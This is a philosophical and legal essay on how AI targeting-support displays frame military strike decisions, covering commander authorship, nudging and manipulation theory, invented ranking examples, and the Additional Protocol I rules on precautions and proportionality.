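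Deference doesn't always reduce authorship much. An officer who trusts a rangefinder still decides whether to fire. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes an ideal case in which software handles technical details and people spend more time on larger questions, such as whether an attack complies with the law. An officer loses far more authorship by letting the software decide whether the expected deaths are acceptable.

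### How human briefings frame a strike

The comparison with human briefings is plausible partly because people can frame options heavily. In December 2019, after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, Pentagon officials gave President Trump a list of possible responses. According to a New York Times report reprinted by Firstpost, the list included strikes on Iranian ships and missile facilities and on Iranian-backed militias. Officials added the option of killing Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander, mainly to make the others seem reasonable.

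Trump at first chose to strike the militias. A few days later, after demonstrators stormed the US embassy in Baghdad, he ordered the killing of Soleimani, which stunned the officials. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said some characterisations from other sources were false, but did not elaborate.

In *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani*, Friend, Karlin and DeJonge Schulman (2020) draw on their years in the Pentagon and the White House to describe what they call the Goldilocks method, in which planners offer one option that is too mild, one that is too extreme and one that is just right. They consider it deceptive and dangerous, because planners examine the throwaway options less carefully and the person deciding may not know which options those are. They still treat Soleimani's killing as Trump's choice.

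If the report is accurate, the officials framed the list deliberately and Trump chose the option they had hoped to steer him away from, so it is easy to call the decision his. It would have been harder if he had picked a middle option only because the extreme one made it look moderate. Even then, few people would say the officials had made the decision instead of him, though they might say he had made it less independently.

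### What may be different about software

A widely used display can frame decisions across an entire military, not just in one meeting as a human briefer does. Harper reports that the Pentagon's deputy secretary ordered Maven's transition to a formal, long-term programme in March 2026.

Suppose 20 briefers each have habits that shift the approval rate for some type of target by 10 percentage points, ten of them upwards and ten downwards. If they share 1,000 decisions equally, the shifts cancel out. A single display that raises the approval rate by 10 points across all 1,000 decisions produces 100 extra strikes, so people near the targets have much more reason to care about the display. But an officer who is 10 points more likely to approve is in the same position whether a colleague or a screen caused the shift, so repeating the shift across many decisions doesn't make any one of them less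 the officer's own.

Repetition does make second opinions less useful, because a colleague who looks at the same display will see the same target at the top. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine a similar problem in hiring. They find that several equally good algorithms have an advantage over one, because they draw on more varied judgements. They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect, since the results follow directly from one ranking. An army that checked its single display for bias could likewise find it more easily.

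Speed threatens authorship more directly than framing does, since nobody can weigh reasons without time to read them. But the loss of authorship would then come from the lack of time. A human briefer who allowed 20 seconds for each target would cause the same problem, and an officer could have an hour to consider exactly the same list.

A commander can also ask a human briefer how they know something, what they left out and whether they have doubts. With a conventional display, the commander can get answers only to questions its designers anticipated. Language models allow more questions, but *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) argues that a new difficulty arises with agents built around them, which plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. Suppose a commander asks which of several trucks is carrying a hostage. An agent could choose which sensors to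 use, treat some blue in three camera images as a match for the hostage's clothes, and decide when it had enough evidence.

Davidovic says it is unclear how far armies have gone with such uses. She concludes that human judgement becomes ineffectual where these agents operate, and that armies can't justifiably use them to combine data or manage battles in lethal settings for the foreseeable future. Human intelligence staff also choose where to look and interpret what they find, so delegating that work can't by itself end a commander's authorship. But software can't be a colleague who answers for the judgement, as an analyst can. Davidovic's objection also goes beyond framing, because the agent's choices affect which facts have been collected for the display to present.

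### Options that never appear

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, uses the term "triage trap" for a pattern in which software determines which options reach a commander. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the other targets never appear, so reading the list carefully can't solve the problem.

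Talbert describes a training exercise in which software monitored hotel cameras. A role-player lowered his head, wore a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The software failed to track him and gave that camera a lower priority, while it promoted stronger matches elsewhere. After another sensor indicated that he might have left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. Without the sensor reading, an operator could have judged every promoted image carefully and still missed him.

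A threshold of 0.80 removes B from the invented queue, whereas listing B last frames it. A commander who never sees B, studies the ammunition store (E) and approves a strike is the author of the decision to strike E rather than leave it alone, but not of a choice of E over B, because the commander never compared them. Whoever set the threshold settled that comparison, perhaps unknowingly.

Removing options isn't always wrong. Friend and colleagues want staff to keep bad military options from reaching a president, and detection software needs some threshold. A commander who chose the threshold, or knows about it and can inspect what fell below it, keeps some authorship of the selection. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets and competing interpretations, even if this takes longer. He accepts that missile defence, where seconds matter, can't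 keep every safeguard.

### What the argument does not justify

The argument shows only that at least one framed decision had an author, not that a particular commander was the author of a particular strike. Officers can lose authorship through haste, deference or ignorance of the alternatives, and every display they use will also have framed the targets.

Some framing is unavoidable, but that doesn't make a particular framing acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview on a crowded underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

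*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* replies that if Jones has to bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or helpfully, so the example shows only that we shouldn't steer people into harm. If every available framing is equally manipulative, the manipulation can't be a reason to prefer one to another. This is correct, but displays can differ both in the strikes they favour and in how strongly they influence people.

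The argument doesn't excuse designers either. A driver who knowingly takes a robber to a bank shares the blame even though the robber freely chose to rob it. Similarly, a commander can be the author of a strike while the designer remains responsible for a foreseeable increase in such strikes. Greipl's article for the Lieber Institute supports this division of responsibility. She describes people's relationship with decision-support software as extending over the system's whole life, from the choice to invest in it to the evaluation after its use.

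### Would another display have changed the decision?

If authorship is a matter of degree, one possible test of it is whether the commander would have made the same decision with another reasonable display. A display is reasonable if it is accurate, gives access to the same facts and options, and is one that a competent designer could have chosen in good faith.

Chwang proposes a similar test for medical consent. A patient is free of a framing effect if they would still consent under any alternative frame. The test doesn't require a neutral frame, which Chwang doubts anyone could identify.

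Chwang applies this demanding standard to medicine, where the stakes are high and doctors know much more than patients, but not to buying a bicycle. Strikes also involve high stakes and unequal knowledge. However, a patient who consents gives up their own right, while a commander who approves a strike cannot give up the rights of the people it will kill. The standard can help show how far the decision was the commander's own, but not whether the strike was permissible.

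Suppose all five ways of sorting the invented queue are reasonable. An officer who would approve a strike on E under every sorting rule scores five out of five for that decision. An officer who would approve a strike on the vehicle (D) only when the list is sorted by time scores one out of five.

Nobody can measure this score directly, because an officer who has judged a target once can't judge it afresh four more times. Trials with separate groups give only limits. In the invented trial, 60 per cent of officers approved D with the list sorted by time, and 35 per cent with the other list. If those rates hold for officers in general, between 25 and 95 officers in 100 would change their decision depending on the list, but the trial can't identify which ones. The lower limit applies if sorting by time never makes anyone less willing to approve. In that case 35 would approve with either list,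 40 would refuse with either, and 25 would approve only with the list sorted by time. The upper limit applies if nobody would approve with both lists. Then 60 would approve only with the list sorted by time, 35 only with the other, and five with neither.

Even a perfect measurement could mislead, because an officer who approves everything after 20 seconds would make the same decision with any display and get a perfect score. Baker would too, if Baker always followed the software's recommendation. The test doesn't detect the deference that worries Wood, so a high score is evidence of authorship only if the officer also weighed the reasons.

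A low score can be misleading when the options are close. Kozlovski calls it "reasons underdetermination" when the reasons do not favour a single course of action. An officer might spend an hour comparing E, which has more military value, with the radar (C), where a strike would probably kill no civilians, and conclude that either choice is defensible. If the officer then picks whichever is listed first, a display that listed the other first would have changed the choice, but the officer still made it after weighing the reasons.

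Some philosophers think this kind of dependence generally does not undermine consent. Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, argues that a tendency to reverse a choice when the options are described in a different but equivalent way does not by itself make consent invalid. *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* compares the patient to a diner who orders the salad special but would have ordered steak if the waiter had mentioned that instead. The waiter should still bring the salad. Part of this defence is that competent adults are entitled to make irrational choices about their own lives. Officers have no such entitlement when they decide whether other people die. A strike can therefore be an officer's own decision and still be open to objection because the officer would have refused it if the list had been ordered differently.

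The test can also give a low score to an officer who decided well. Suppose one display shows the date of the three-week-old report beside B's label, and another keeps the date in a file one click away. An officer using the first display notices the date, doubts the label and refuses the strike. With the second display, the same officer would not have opened the file and would have approved the strike. The refusal depends on the display, but the officer refused because the evidence was old.

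## Framing that carries reasons and framing that does not

The officer who refuses to strike the command post (B) after seeing the old date beside its label is responding to a reason. The display also influences an officer who approves a strike on the vehicle (D) because it comes first on a shuffled list, but its place on that list is not a reason to strike it.

The main reply to the inevitability argument builds on this difference. On this view, although every display frames its targets and framing by itself does not remove authorship, designers can usually choose whether the framing helps people respond to the reasons for and against a decision or gets in their way.

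### Nudges as reasons

Critics and defenders of nudging have mostly agreed that it works by bypassing people's reasoning. The philosopher Neil Levy rejects this premise in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019). For Levy, a mental process is reasoning if its function is to respond to reasons according to their actual force, whether or not the person notices it. Many reactions to layout count as reasoning in this sense, because people treat a prominent option as one that somebody has recommended. Levy takes this idea from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who objects in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* to justifying nudges on the grounds that people lack rationality.

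Levy discusses an experiment in which lung specialists read about a patient and 54 per cent ordered a CT scan. When other specialists read that a doctor had already ordered the scan, 71 per cent let it go ahead. The researchers attributed the difference to an irrational bias, because they thought only the clinical information should matter. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence about what the patient needs. That seems right, although the experiment can't show whether a shift of 17 percentage points was the right size.

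Levy treats ballots the same way. Voters who favour the first name respond as if someone had recommended that candidate. When officials draw the order by lot, nobody has recommended anyone, so the voters' reasoning goes wrong. Levy compares bad defaults and misleading frames to lies, which also work through a person's reasoning. On this account, an officer who trusts a misleading list may be reasoning normally from bad information.

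Levy's defence therefore depends on what a frame conveys. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, he suggests that a process belongs to reasoning when it "regularly and reliably supports better deliberation". Whether favouring the top of a list meets that standard depends on how the software orders the lists an officer uses. In *Nudges to reason*, a reply to the critic Geoff Keeling, Levy (2017) allowed at most that nudges of this sort may threaten autonomy when people use them in certain ways. Giving an officer a list whose order has nothing to do with the targets could be one of those ways.

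### When first place is evidence

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie supplied much of the evidence that frames can convey information. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006), they pointed out that people can use logically equivalent descriptions in different circumstances. People are more likely to call a glass half empty if it was full before, and half full if it was empty before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore sensibly guess that the glass used to be fuller, even though the speaker didn't say so.

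Two descriptions may contain the same facts, but the choice of one over the other is a further fact, which complicates the idea of a framing effect. So an officer who reacts differently to two orderings of the same targets has not necessarily made a mistake.

An invented example shows how much an order can convey. Software has proposed 100 targets, spread over 38 short lists, and 70 of them are valid, meaning that each really is the military object its label describes. Before looking at the order, an officer should give any one of them a 70 per cent chance of being valid. Suppose a valid target comes first on its list with probability 0.5 and an invalid one with probability 0.1. Then 35 of the 70 valid targets come first, and so do 3 of the 30 invalid ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a target in first place is valid:

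P(valid | first) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.35 / 0.38 ≈ 0.92

Being listed first raises the chance that a target is valid from 70 to about 92 per cent. A lower place reduces it to about 56 per cent, because 35 of the remaining 62 targets are valid. An officer is therefore right to trust the first target more if the software has used information the officer can't see, such as an intercept above the officer's security clearance.

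Now suppose the software shuffles each list. A target's position then doesn't depend on whether it is valid, so the chance that the first target is valid stays at 70 per cent. An officer who still reads first place as a sign of quality will expect about 3 of the 38 targets listed first to be invalid, but about 11 will be.

A different mistake can occur when the software sorts by a score that is already on the screen. Suppose the officer reads the first target's score and correctly raises the estimate from 70 to 92 per cent. The target is first because of that score, so its rank adds no new evidence. If the officer counts the rank as evidence anyway, and gives it the same strength as before, the estimate rises to about 98 per cent. The officer then thinks the risk of error is about 1 in 59, when it is about 1 in 13.

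| How the software orders the list | True chance that the first target is valid | Estimate if the officer counts first place as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| By data the officer can't see | 92% | 92% |
| At random | 70% | 92% |
| By a score the officer has already taken into account | 92% | 98% |

A target's rank can help an officer who doesn't know whether 0.83 is a high score for this software, because it shows how the target compares with the others. But for an officer who knows how to read the score, the rank doesn't help in judging whether that target is valid.

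The lists could look identical in all three cases, so the officer needs to know the sorting rule to judge how much weight to give first place. Levy argues that people who are tired or overloaded are right to rely more on other people's judgement, because they are temporarily less expert. That makes sense here if the order draws on evidence the officer can't see, but a tired officer is also less likely to check whether it does.

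### Good reasons and careless designers

Levy focuses mainly on the person who receives a nudge. Other philosophers look at the person who gives it and ask what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moti Gorin's 2018 proposal that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it leads people towards whatever the reasons support, and would lead them elsewhere if the reasons were different.

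Gorin (2014) gives an example of framing in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*. Ms Jackson, aged 90, thinks no treatment that might extend her life is futile. Her doctor has decided against giving her an expensive treatment but doesn't want to say so. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive it, he tells her that 10 per cent don't, and she turns it down. Both figures are true, but the doctor picks the one that would lead her away from the choice her own values support.

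In another of Gorin's cases, a doctor uses the same technique to help a severely depressed patient make a choice that fits her considered judgement but is hard to make while she is ill. Gorin still calls this manipulation, but says it isn't wrong. If the same technique can work against one patient's reasons and in favour of another's, the technique alone can't determine whether a frame is objectionable.

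Manipulators can also use good reasons. Gorin imagines someone who plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months and prepares by giving the victim sensible advice and sound arguments. He then has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything the victim came to believe was well supported, yet Gorin thinks the victim was manipulated, because the schemer cared about good arguments only as a way to win the victim's trust.

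In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk makes this indifference central to his account. He argues that manipulators are negligent in that they don't care whether their method reveals reasons to the other person, meaning that it helps the person to act on reasons because they recognise them. Klenk tests for this by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. Manipulation doesn't require a plan to deceive, so people can manipulate without intending to.

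Suppose a vendor's trials show that officers approve more strikes when the software sorts targets by military value. The vendor adopts that order to make its product look effective, and would have chosen alphabetical order if that had produced more approvals. The order is relevant because military value is a reason for a strike. But the vendor fails Klenk's test, because it was willing to use alphabetical order, which gives officers no information about the reasons for a strike.

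Klenk adds that the chosen method must actually reveal reasons. Taken literally, this means a conscientious designer whose layout turns out to confuse people counts as a manipulator, which conflicts with the idea that manipulation is a lack of care. His account is more convincing about people who care how they influence others but not what those others decide. Someone who puts up a poster describing a medicine's real benefits need not care about every reader's aims. Similarly, a firm that wants officers to see what matters about each target, but doesn't care how many they approve, is not manipulating them.

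The vendor's motive does not make the current list less informative. An officer who studies the military value of the first target and approves the strike has as good a claim to authorship of the decision as one whose list came from a more scrupulous firm. The motive matters more for the next version, because the vendor will drop the useful ordering as soon as another produces more approvals. We have to examine a particular display itself to find out whether it helps.

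### Displays as instruments

In a 2018 paper on meaningful human control of autonomous weapons, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for systems to meet. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. These reasons include plain facts, such as that an object is a tank. The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper technical and moral understanding of what it can do.

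*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2022) uses a thermometer to explain tracking. The mercury rises and falls with the room's temperature but doesn't move when only the humidity changes, because it tracks temperature alone. In the paper's other example, a person who always takes the job with the higher salary tracks money, which may or may not coincide with how rewarding the work is.

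Requiring a targeting display to track the reasons of the relevant people is ambiguous, which could mean tracking a commander's habits or tracking the facts that count for or against a strike. Software that learns which targets a commander usually approves and promotes them tracks the commander's habits. If the commander tends to overlook civilians, the list will reflect that. A display should instead track the facts, including those the commander would rather not consider.

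Wood objects that people can have meaningful control over things that track no moral reasons. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a colleague whose medical condition makes cold dangerous is coming to visit. The thermostat can't respond to that reason for a warmer room. Even a thermostat that could detect Wood's thick sweater might cool the room further, which would be worse for the colleague. Wood says he still controls the thermostat, and the failure is his for not thinking of his colleague. He adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, because nobody expects a weapon to make decisions.

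This is a good objection to the tracking condition for weapons, but it doesn't extend to advice. Wood can excuse the thermostat because it carries out a decision that somebody else was supposed to think through before setting it. A commander using a targeting display is still doing that thinking and relies on the display for the facts. The display is therefore more like a thermometer, which is faulty if it responds to humidity, however much control its owner has over it. Wood also treats decision-support systems separately, as the ones to which people may hand over their will.

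His objection does correct one possible misunderstanding. A display's emphasis only has to vary with the right facts. The display doesn't have to understand or weigh reasons, any more than a thermometer has to understand heat. Known faults may also do little harm. An owner who knows that a thermometer always reads three degrees too high can subtract three. An officer who knows that a list is alphabetical can try to disregard the order, but can't correct for a hidden formula.

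### A test with two parts

A working thermometer does two things, and a display's emphasis should do the same. This gives two questions to ask about any list, colour or alarm:

1. If a reason for or against a strike changed, would the emphasis change with it?
2. If only irrelevant features changed, would the emphasis stay as it was?

A designer can answer both by changing one fact at a time. In one version of the invented queue, a school reopens next to the ammunition store (E), raising the expected number of civilian deaths from one to four. In another, only the store's name changes, to "weapons depot" as before. The priority score in the table uses the earlier formula with w set to 1, so one expected death cancels one point of military value.

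| Sorting rule | The school reopens | The name changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected civilian deaths | E falls from second to fourth | No change |
| Priority score | E falls from first to third | No change |
| Highest confidence | No change | No change |
| Alphabetical by type | No change | E falls from first to last |

Alphabetical order fails both parts because it does not depend on the children but does depend on the word. Sorting by deaths or by the priority score passes both. Sorting by confidence passes the second part. It fails the first when the change is in civilian deaths, but would pass if the change were in the quality of the evidence. The result therefore depends on which reason the designer varies, and a display may reflect one reason but not another. Which reasons a targeting display has to reflect is a separate question.

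Each part catches faults that the other misses. If every target has the same yellow box, the boxes pass the second part because they never change, but they fail the first for the same reason. An alarm that sounds when civilians approach a target, but also whenever the video feed switches cameras, passes the first part and fails the second. A shuffled list fails both, since its order can change when nothing about the targets has, and it doesn't change systematically when the reasons do.

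The test also applies to the officer who would refuse a strike on B with one display and approve it with another. The first display shows the report's date beside the label, so a newer report would change what the officer sees. The second keeps the date in a file, and B looks the same whether the report is three hours or three weeks old. Both displays influence the decision, but only the first makes it depend on the age of the evidence.

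### Too much weight

A display can pass both parts of the test and still mislead. Suppose a countdown fills half the screen whenever a target is about to leave. It correctly shows ten minutes for D, and it changes only with the time available. But it may make the officer forget that D's label is wrong 36 times in 100.

The test checks the direction of a change in emphasis but not its size. Levy's definition of reasoning is stricter because it requires people to respond to a reason according to its actual force. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar standard from the philosopher Robert Noggle, under which a person's attention is less than ideal if they focus too much on something less relevant to the choice. Strong emphasis isn't always excessive by this standard. The encyclopedia notes that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking do not seem obviously manipulative, even when they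 add no information. A photograph of the school beside E could likewise help an officer give the number of expected deaths the weight it deserves.

When the question is factual, researchers can sometimes measure how much weight is too much. In the invented example, first place on a list based on hidden data justifies a rise from 70 to 92 per cent. If officers behaved as if it justified 98, the designer would know they were over-reacting. Researchers have no comparable way to measure how much one expected death should count against a military gain. A designer who displays the casualty figure twice as large has to defend that choice on moral grounds.

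Features that each work well alone can also be excessive in combination. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) treat a medical display as a set of separate cues, each of which can influence how a doctor thinks. They observed six intensive-care teams and had 25 physicians think aloud about difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Besides leading doctors to accept or reject advice, the cues had other effects, such as helping them resolve contradictions or prompting them to consider alternatives.

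This is a reason to test the parts of a display both separately and together. Suppose a single score puts a target first, colours it red and triggers a sound. Each of these signals reflects the score, but an officer who treated them as three independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as first place in the example, would raise their confidence from 70 to 99.7 per cent, when the score justified only 92.

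### The right decision by the wrong route

Another objection concerns how the officer arrives at a decision. On a list sorted by fewest civilian deaths, the radar (C) comes first. One officer approves a strike on C because it will probably kill nobody, and another approves it because C is at the top. The list's order reflects a good reason for the strike, but it would be odd to say that both officers acted on that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a theory of manipulation by the philosopher Massimo Renzo that covers such cases. He holds that a manipulator may intentionally lead people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

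Levy could reply that the second officer did have a reason, because listing a target first amounts to recommending it, and the recommendation was sound. This reply has some force if the officer knows how the list works and has good reason to trust it, but it fails if the officer would have approved whatever came first. Re-sorting the list by confidence would show the difference, because the second officer would then approve the rocket launcher (A), with its six expected deaths.

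Klenk's idea of revealing reasons suggests a partial remedy, which is to make the emphasis lead the officer to the fact behind it. If a list puts C first because of its low death toll, it should show the toll of zero beside C. The officer can then act on that reason, but may still ignore it. The test can therefore establish that a display supports authorship, but not that a particular commander exercised it.

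It matters whether framing influences a commander by giving reasons, because a commander ought to be able to justify a killing, and "the target was at the top of the list" doesn't justify one, even if the strike was lawful.

### Good aims and bad effects

A designer may want to help officers respond to reasons and still make their decisions worse. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes cases in which someone tries to persuade you of a claim they sincerely and reasonably believe. They withhold a true fact that you might take as evidence against the claim, because they think it would mislead you.

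Suppose a designer finds that officers reject too many correct labels when they see that a report is three weeks old. Buildings don't move, so most labels based on reports that old are still correct. The designer removes the dates, and officers make fewer mistakes overall. Then an enemy unit leaves a command post and a family moves in. The old report still supports the label, and without the date the officer has no way to notice that the report is out of date.

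The designer meant to improve decisions and on average did, but the display fails the first part of the test because it no longer changes with the age of the evidence. It might be better to keep the date and add how often labels of that age turn out to be right. The test is meant to exclude the designer's aims, so a well-meant display can fail it and the profit-seeking vendor's list can pass. Those aims still matter when we decide whom to blame.

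Passing the test doesn't make a designer's purpose harmless. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that a person can reason well when nudged, and that designers can exploit this to guide people towards the designers' ends. A vendor might clearly and accurately show every reason for a strike but none against it. An officer could then reason faultlessly to a strike that the missing facts would have ruled out. Designers therefore have to apply the first part of the test to reasons against a strike as well as reasons for it.

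### Influence below awareness

The last objection is that emphasis often works before people notice it. An officer's eyes go to the red symbol before the officer starts to think. Even if the symbol is red for a good reason, the colour may seem to have bypassed the officer's judgement.

Levy discusses a test from the philosopher John Doris that would make this distinction precise. A cause of people's behaviour undermines their agency if they would not accept it as a reason for that behaviour once they learned about it. Few officers would say that redness is a reason to attack something. Levy replies that people's opinions about their own reasoning are an unreliable guide to whether a process responds to reasons. If red reliably marks strong evidence, a process that draws the eye to red responds to the strength of the evidence, even if the officer would deny that colour is a reason to attack.

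It is less clear that officers could resist the influence if it misled them. Levy thinks people routinely ignore such cues when they have good reason to, and points out that ballot order mostly affects voters who know little about the candidates. That is not very reassuring about officers with 20 seconds and little information. In *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, De Marco and Douglas argue that people may be able to resist a nudge that is not transparent to them. It also seems possible for people to fail to resist a nudge that has been disclosed, since disclosure left the default about future medical care as effective as before. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar found the same with consumers in seven experiments, and concluded that they did not know how to counter the bias.

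If disclosure protects officers no better, it matters more that the order of presentation reflects the reasons. The objection also applies to every display, since something will always catch the eye first. It therefore doesn't justify preferring emphasis that ignores the reasons.

Authorship depends on where the unnoticed influence leads. Suppose a bright border draws an officer's eye to the date of the report on B. The officer may never know why they looked there, but they know what they read and can weigh it. If the border instead made the officer more willing to approve without leading them to any fact about the target, the officer would have nothing to weigh.

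## Which reasons bear on a strike, and how a display can follow them

To make a display follow the reasons for and against a strike, a designer first has to work out what those reasons are. Many come from the law of armed conflict, whose most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but both accept that its core rules on protecting civilians bind every state as customary law.

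### What the law requires a commander to consider

Under article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. A bridge may meet both conditions while a tank column is about to cross it and fail them a week later, so a label such as "bridge" can't establish that a target is lawful. For the ammunition store (E) in the invented queue, the display must also show who uses the ammunition, what destroying it would achieve now, and when somebody last checked.

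Article 50 defines a civilian as anyone outside the armed forces and a few similar groups. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. When software proposes a person as a target, the display must therefore show which group the person belongs to, or what they are doing and when. A score computed from months of phone records may be evidence of membership, but it can't show what someone is doing today.

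Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The Protocol doesn't specify how much doubt triggers either presumption, but under both, missing evidence can affect whether a strike is lawful. Suppose the command post (B) is a house, and nobody knows whether officers still meet there. A blank field wouldn't alert the commander that the law may now protect the building. The display should put "no evidence of military use for three weeks" beside the label.

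The proportionality rule in article 51 prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That harm includes injuries and damage to civilian property as well as deaths, so the queue's single column of expected deaths is incomplete. The rule also compares the harm with the military advantage, and a display that emphasises only one of them can't support that comparison.

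Article 51 also prohibits a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town or village as a single one. If the rocket launcher (A) and the ammunition store stand in the same village, showing their combined death toll under one heading is useful, but drawing one box around both and offering it as a target could lead the commander to attack unlawfully.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as the Protocol gives to some dams and cultural sites. They must also choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Expected deaths therefore depend on the plan as well as the target. Suppose a strike on E at noon would kill one civilian on average, but using a smaller bomb at three in the morning would reduce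 the average to 0.2. A list that gives only the noon figure leaves out an option the commander has a duty to consider. *The Erosion of Humane Judgement in Targeting* argues that commanders must exhaust such precautions before and during the proportionality assessment.

The duties continue after approval. An attacker must cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. If a school reopens beside E after the commander approves the strike, the display has to alert someone who can still stop it.

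Finally, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, article 57 requires the attacker to choose the one that is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the launcher fires rockets from the store, so that destroying either would end the rocket attacks. The law then favours E, with one expected death, over A, with six. The ratings for military value, 7 and 5, don't show that the two strikes would serve the same purpose. A display should state the purpose of each strike and show alternatives side by side.

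### Reasons to spare a lawful target

The Protocol limits attacks but doesn't require anyone to attack every military objective. Shereshevsky, who developed this point with the legal scholar Yuval Shany, notes that armed forces often hold back for moral, practical or operational reasons, or because they can't attack everything. If human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and software finds 50 a day, lack of capacity no longer limits destruction in the same way, and an army could do far more damage without breaking any rule. Shereshevsky says this is a theoretical argument, and armies in a bitter urban war might cause similar destruction without the software.

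A ranked list makes restraint harder to see as an option, because each row is a proposed strike and there is no row for leaving all five targets alone. A commander might have good reasons to hold off, for example if the enemy is about to surrender or if watching the command post would yield more than destroying it. When staff know of such reasons, the display could include them beside the target.

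A display can't include every reason that bears on a strike. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that software may correctly identify an enemy soldier but miss facts that raise the question of whether to kill him. They mention what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases, in which a soldier is, say, bathing or enjoying the sun. He is still a lawful target, but many people would hesitate to shoot him. Wood and Rebera claim only that the software would not detect this difficulty, not that shooting would be wrong.

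Wood and Rebera think people notice the details that matter, such as a man bathing, through a practical judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. That may overstate the problem, since current AI models can often describe a man bathing. But a designer still can't list in advance every detail that might matter, so a display with fixed fields will sometimes leave out the decisive one. Letting the commander see the video helps, but it takes time and attention, and Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and overload deplete.

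### Grading the five orders

None of the five ways of sorting the queue follows all these reasons.

| Sorting rule | First target | What the order follows | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | A | Strength of the evidence for the label | Partial: ignores advantage and civilian harm |
| Highest military value | B | Military advantage | Partial: ignores doubt and civilian harm |
| Fewest expected civilian deaths | C | Part of the harm to civilians | Partial: ignores doubt and advantage |
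| Least time available | D | Time left to check or act | Weak: a reason to look first, not to strike first |
| Alphabetical by type | E | Nothing relevant | Fail |

Sorting by deaths comes closest to a legal rule, because it gives the order that article 57 requires among targets that offer a similar advantage. It helps less in choosing between the radar (C), which has a value of 3, and the command post, which has a value of 9.

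In law, a target's military value also doesn't make up for doubt about what the target is. The earlier priority formula let it do so by multiplying confidence by military value. With no penalty for deaths, a house with an even chance of being an enemy headquarters and a value of 10 would score 5.0. The rocket launcher would rank below it at 4.8, although its label is almost certainly right. A better display would first separate the targets that staff have verified from those they have not, and rank only the verified ones. The others should stay visible in their own list, with a note of what is missing.

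### Putting a weight on civilian deaths

Suppose staff have now verified all five targets, so that confidence no longer has to enter the calculation. A simple score subtracts a penalty for civilian deaths from military value:

score = military value − (w × expected civilian deaths)

As before, w is the number of points of military value that one expected death cancels.

| Target | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 5 |
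|---|---|---|---|
| A, rocket launcher | −1 | −13 | −25 |
| B, command post | 7 | 3 | −1 |
| C, radar | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D, vehicle | 3 | −3 | −9 |
| E, ammunition store | 6 | 4 | 2 |

B and E tie when 9 − 2w = 7 − w, which gives w = 2. E and C tie when 7 − w = 3, which gives w = 4. So B leads if w is below 2, E leads between 2 and 4, and C leads above 4.

The weight w sets how much military advantage offsets one expected death. Choosing B over E gains two points of value but adds one expected death, and anybody who sets w at 1 has decided that the gain outweighs the death. If a programmer does so in a settings file and the commander sees only that B is ranked first, the programmer has made part of the proportionality judgement. The commander still has to judge whether the harm from the strike on B would be excessive, because being the best of five doesn't make a strike lawful. But if the software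 also hides every target with a negative score, the weight determines which strikes the commander can consider. A disappears once w passes 0.83, D once it passes 2, and B once it passes 4.5.

Other settings can affect the ranking as much as the weight does. If staff rate B at 10 instead of 9, B leads until w reaches 3. If the designer multiplies value by confidence, as in the earlier formula, B loses the lead to E when w reaches 0.23 instead of 2.

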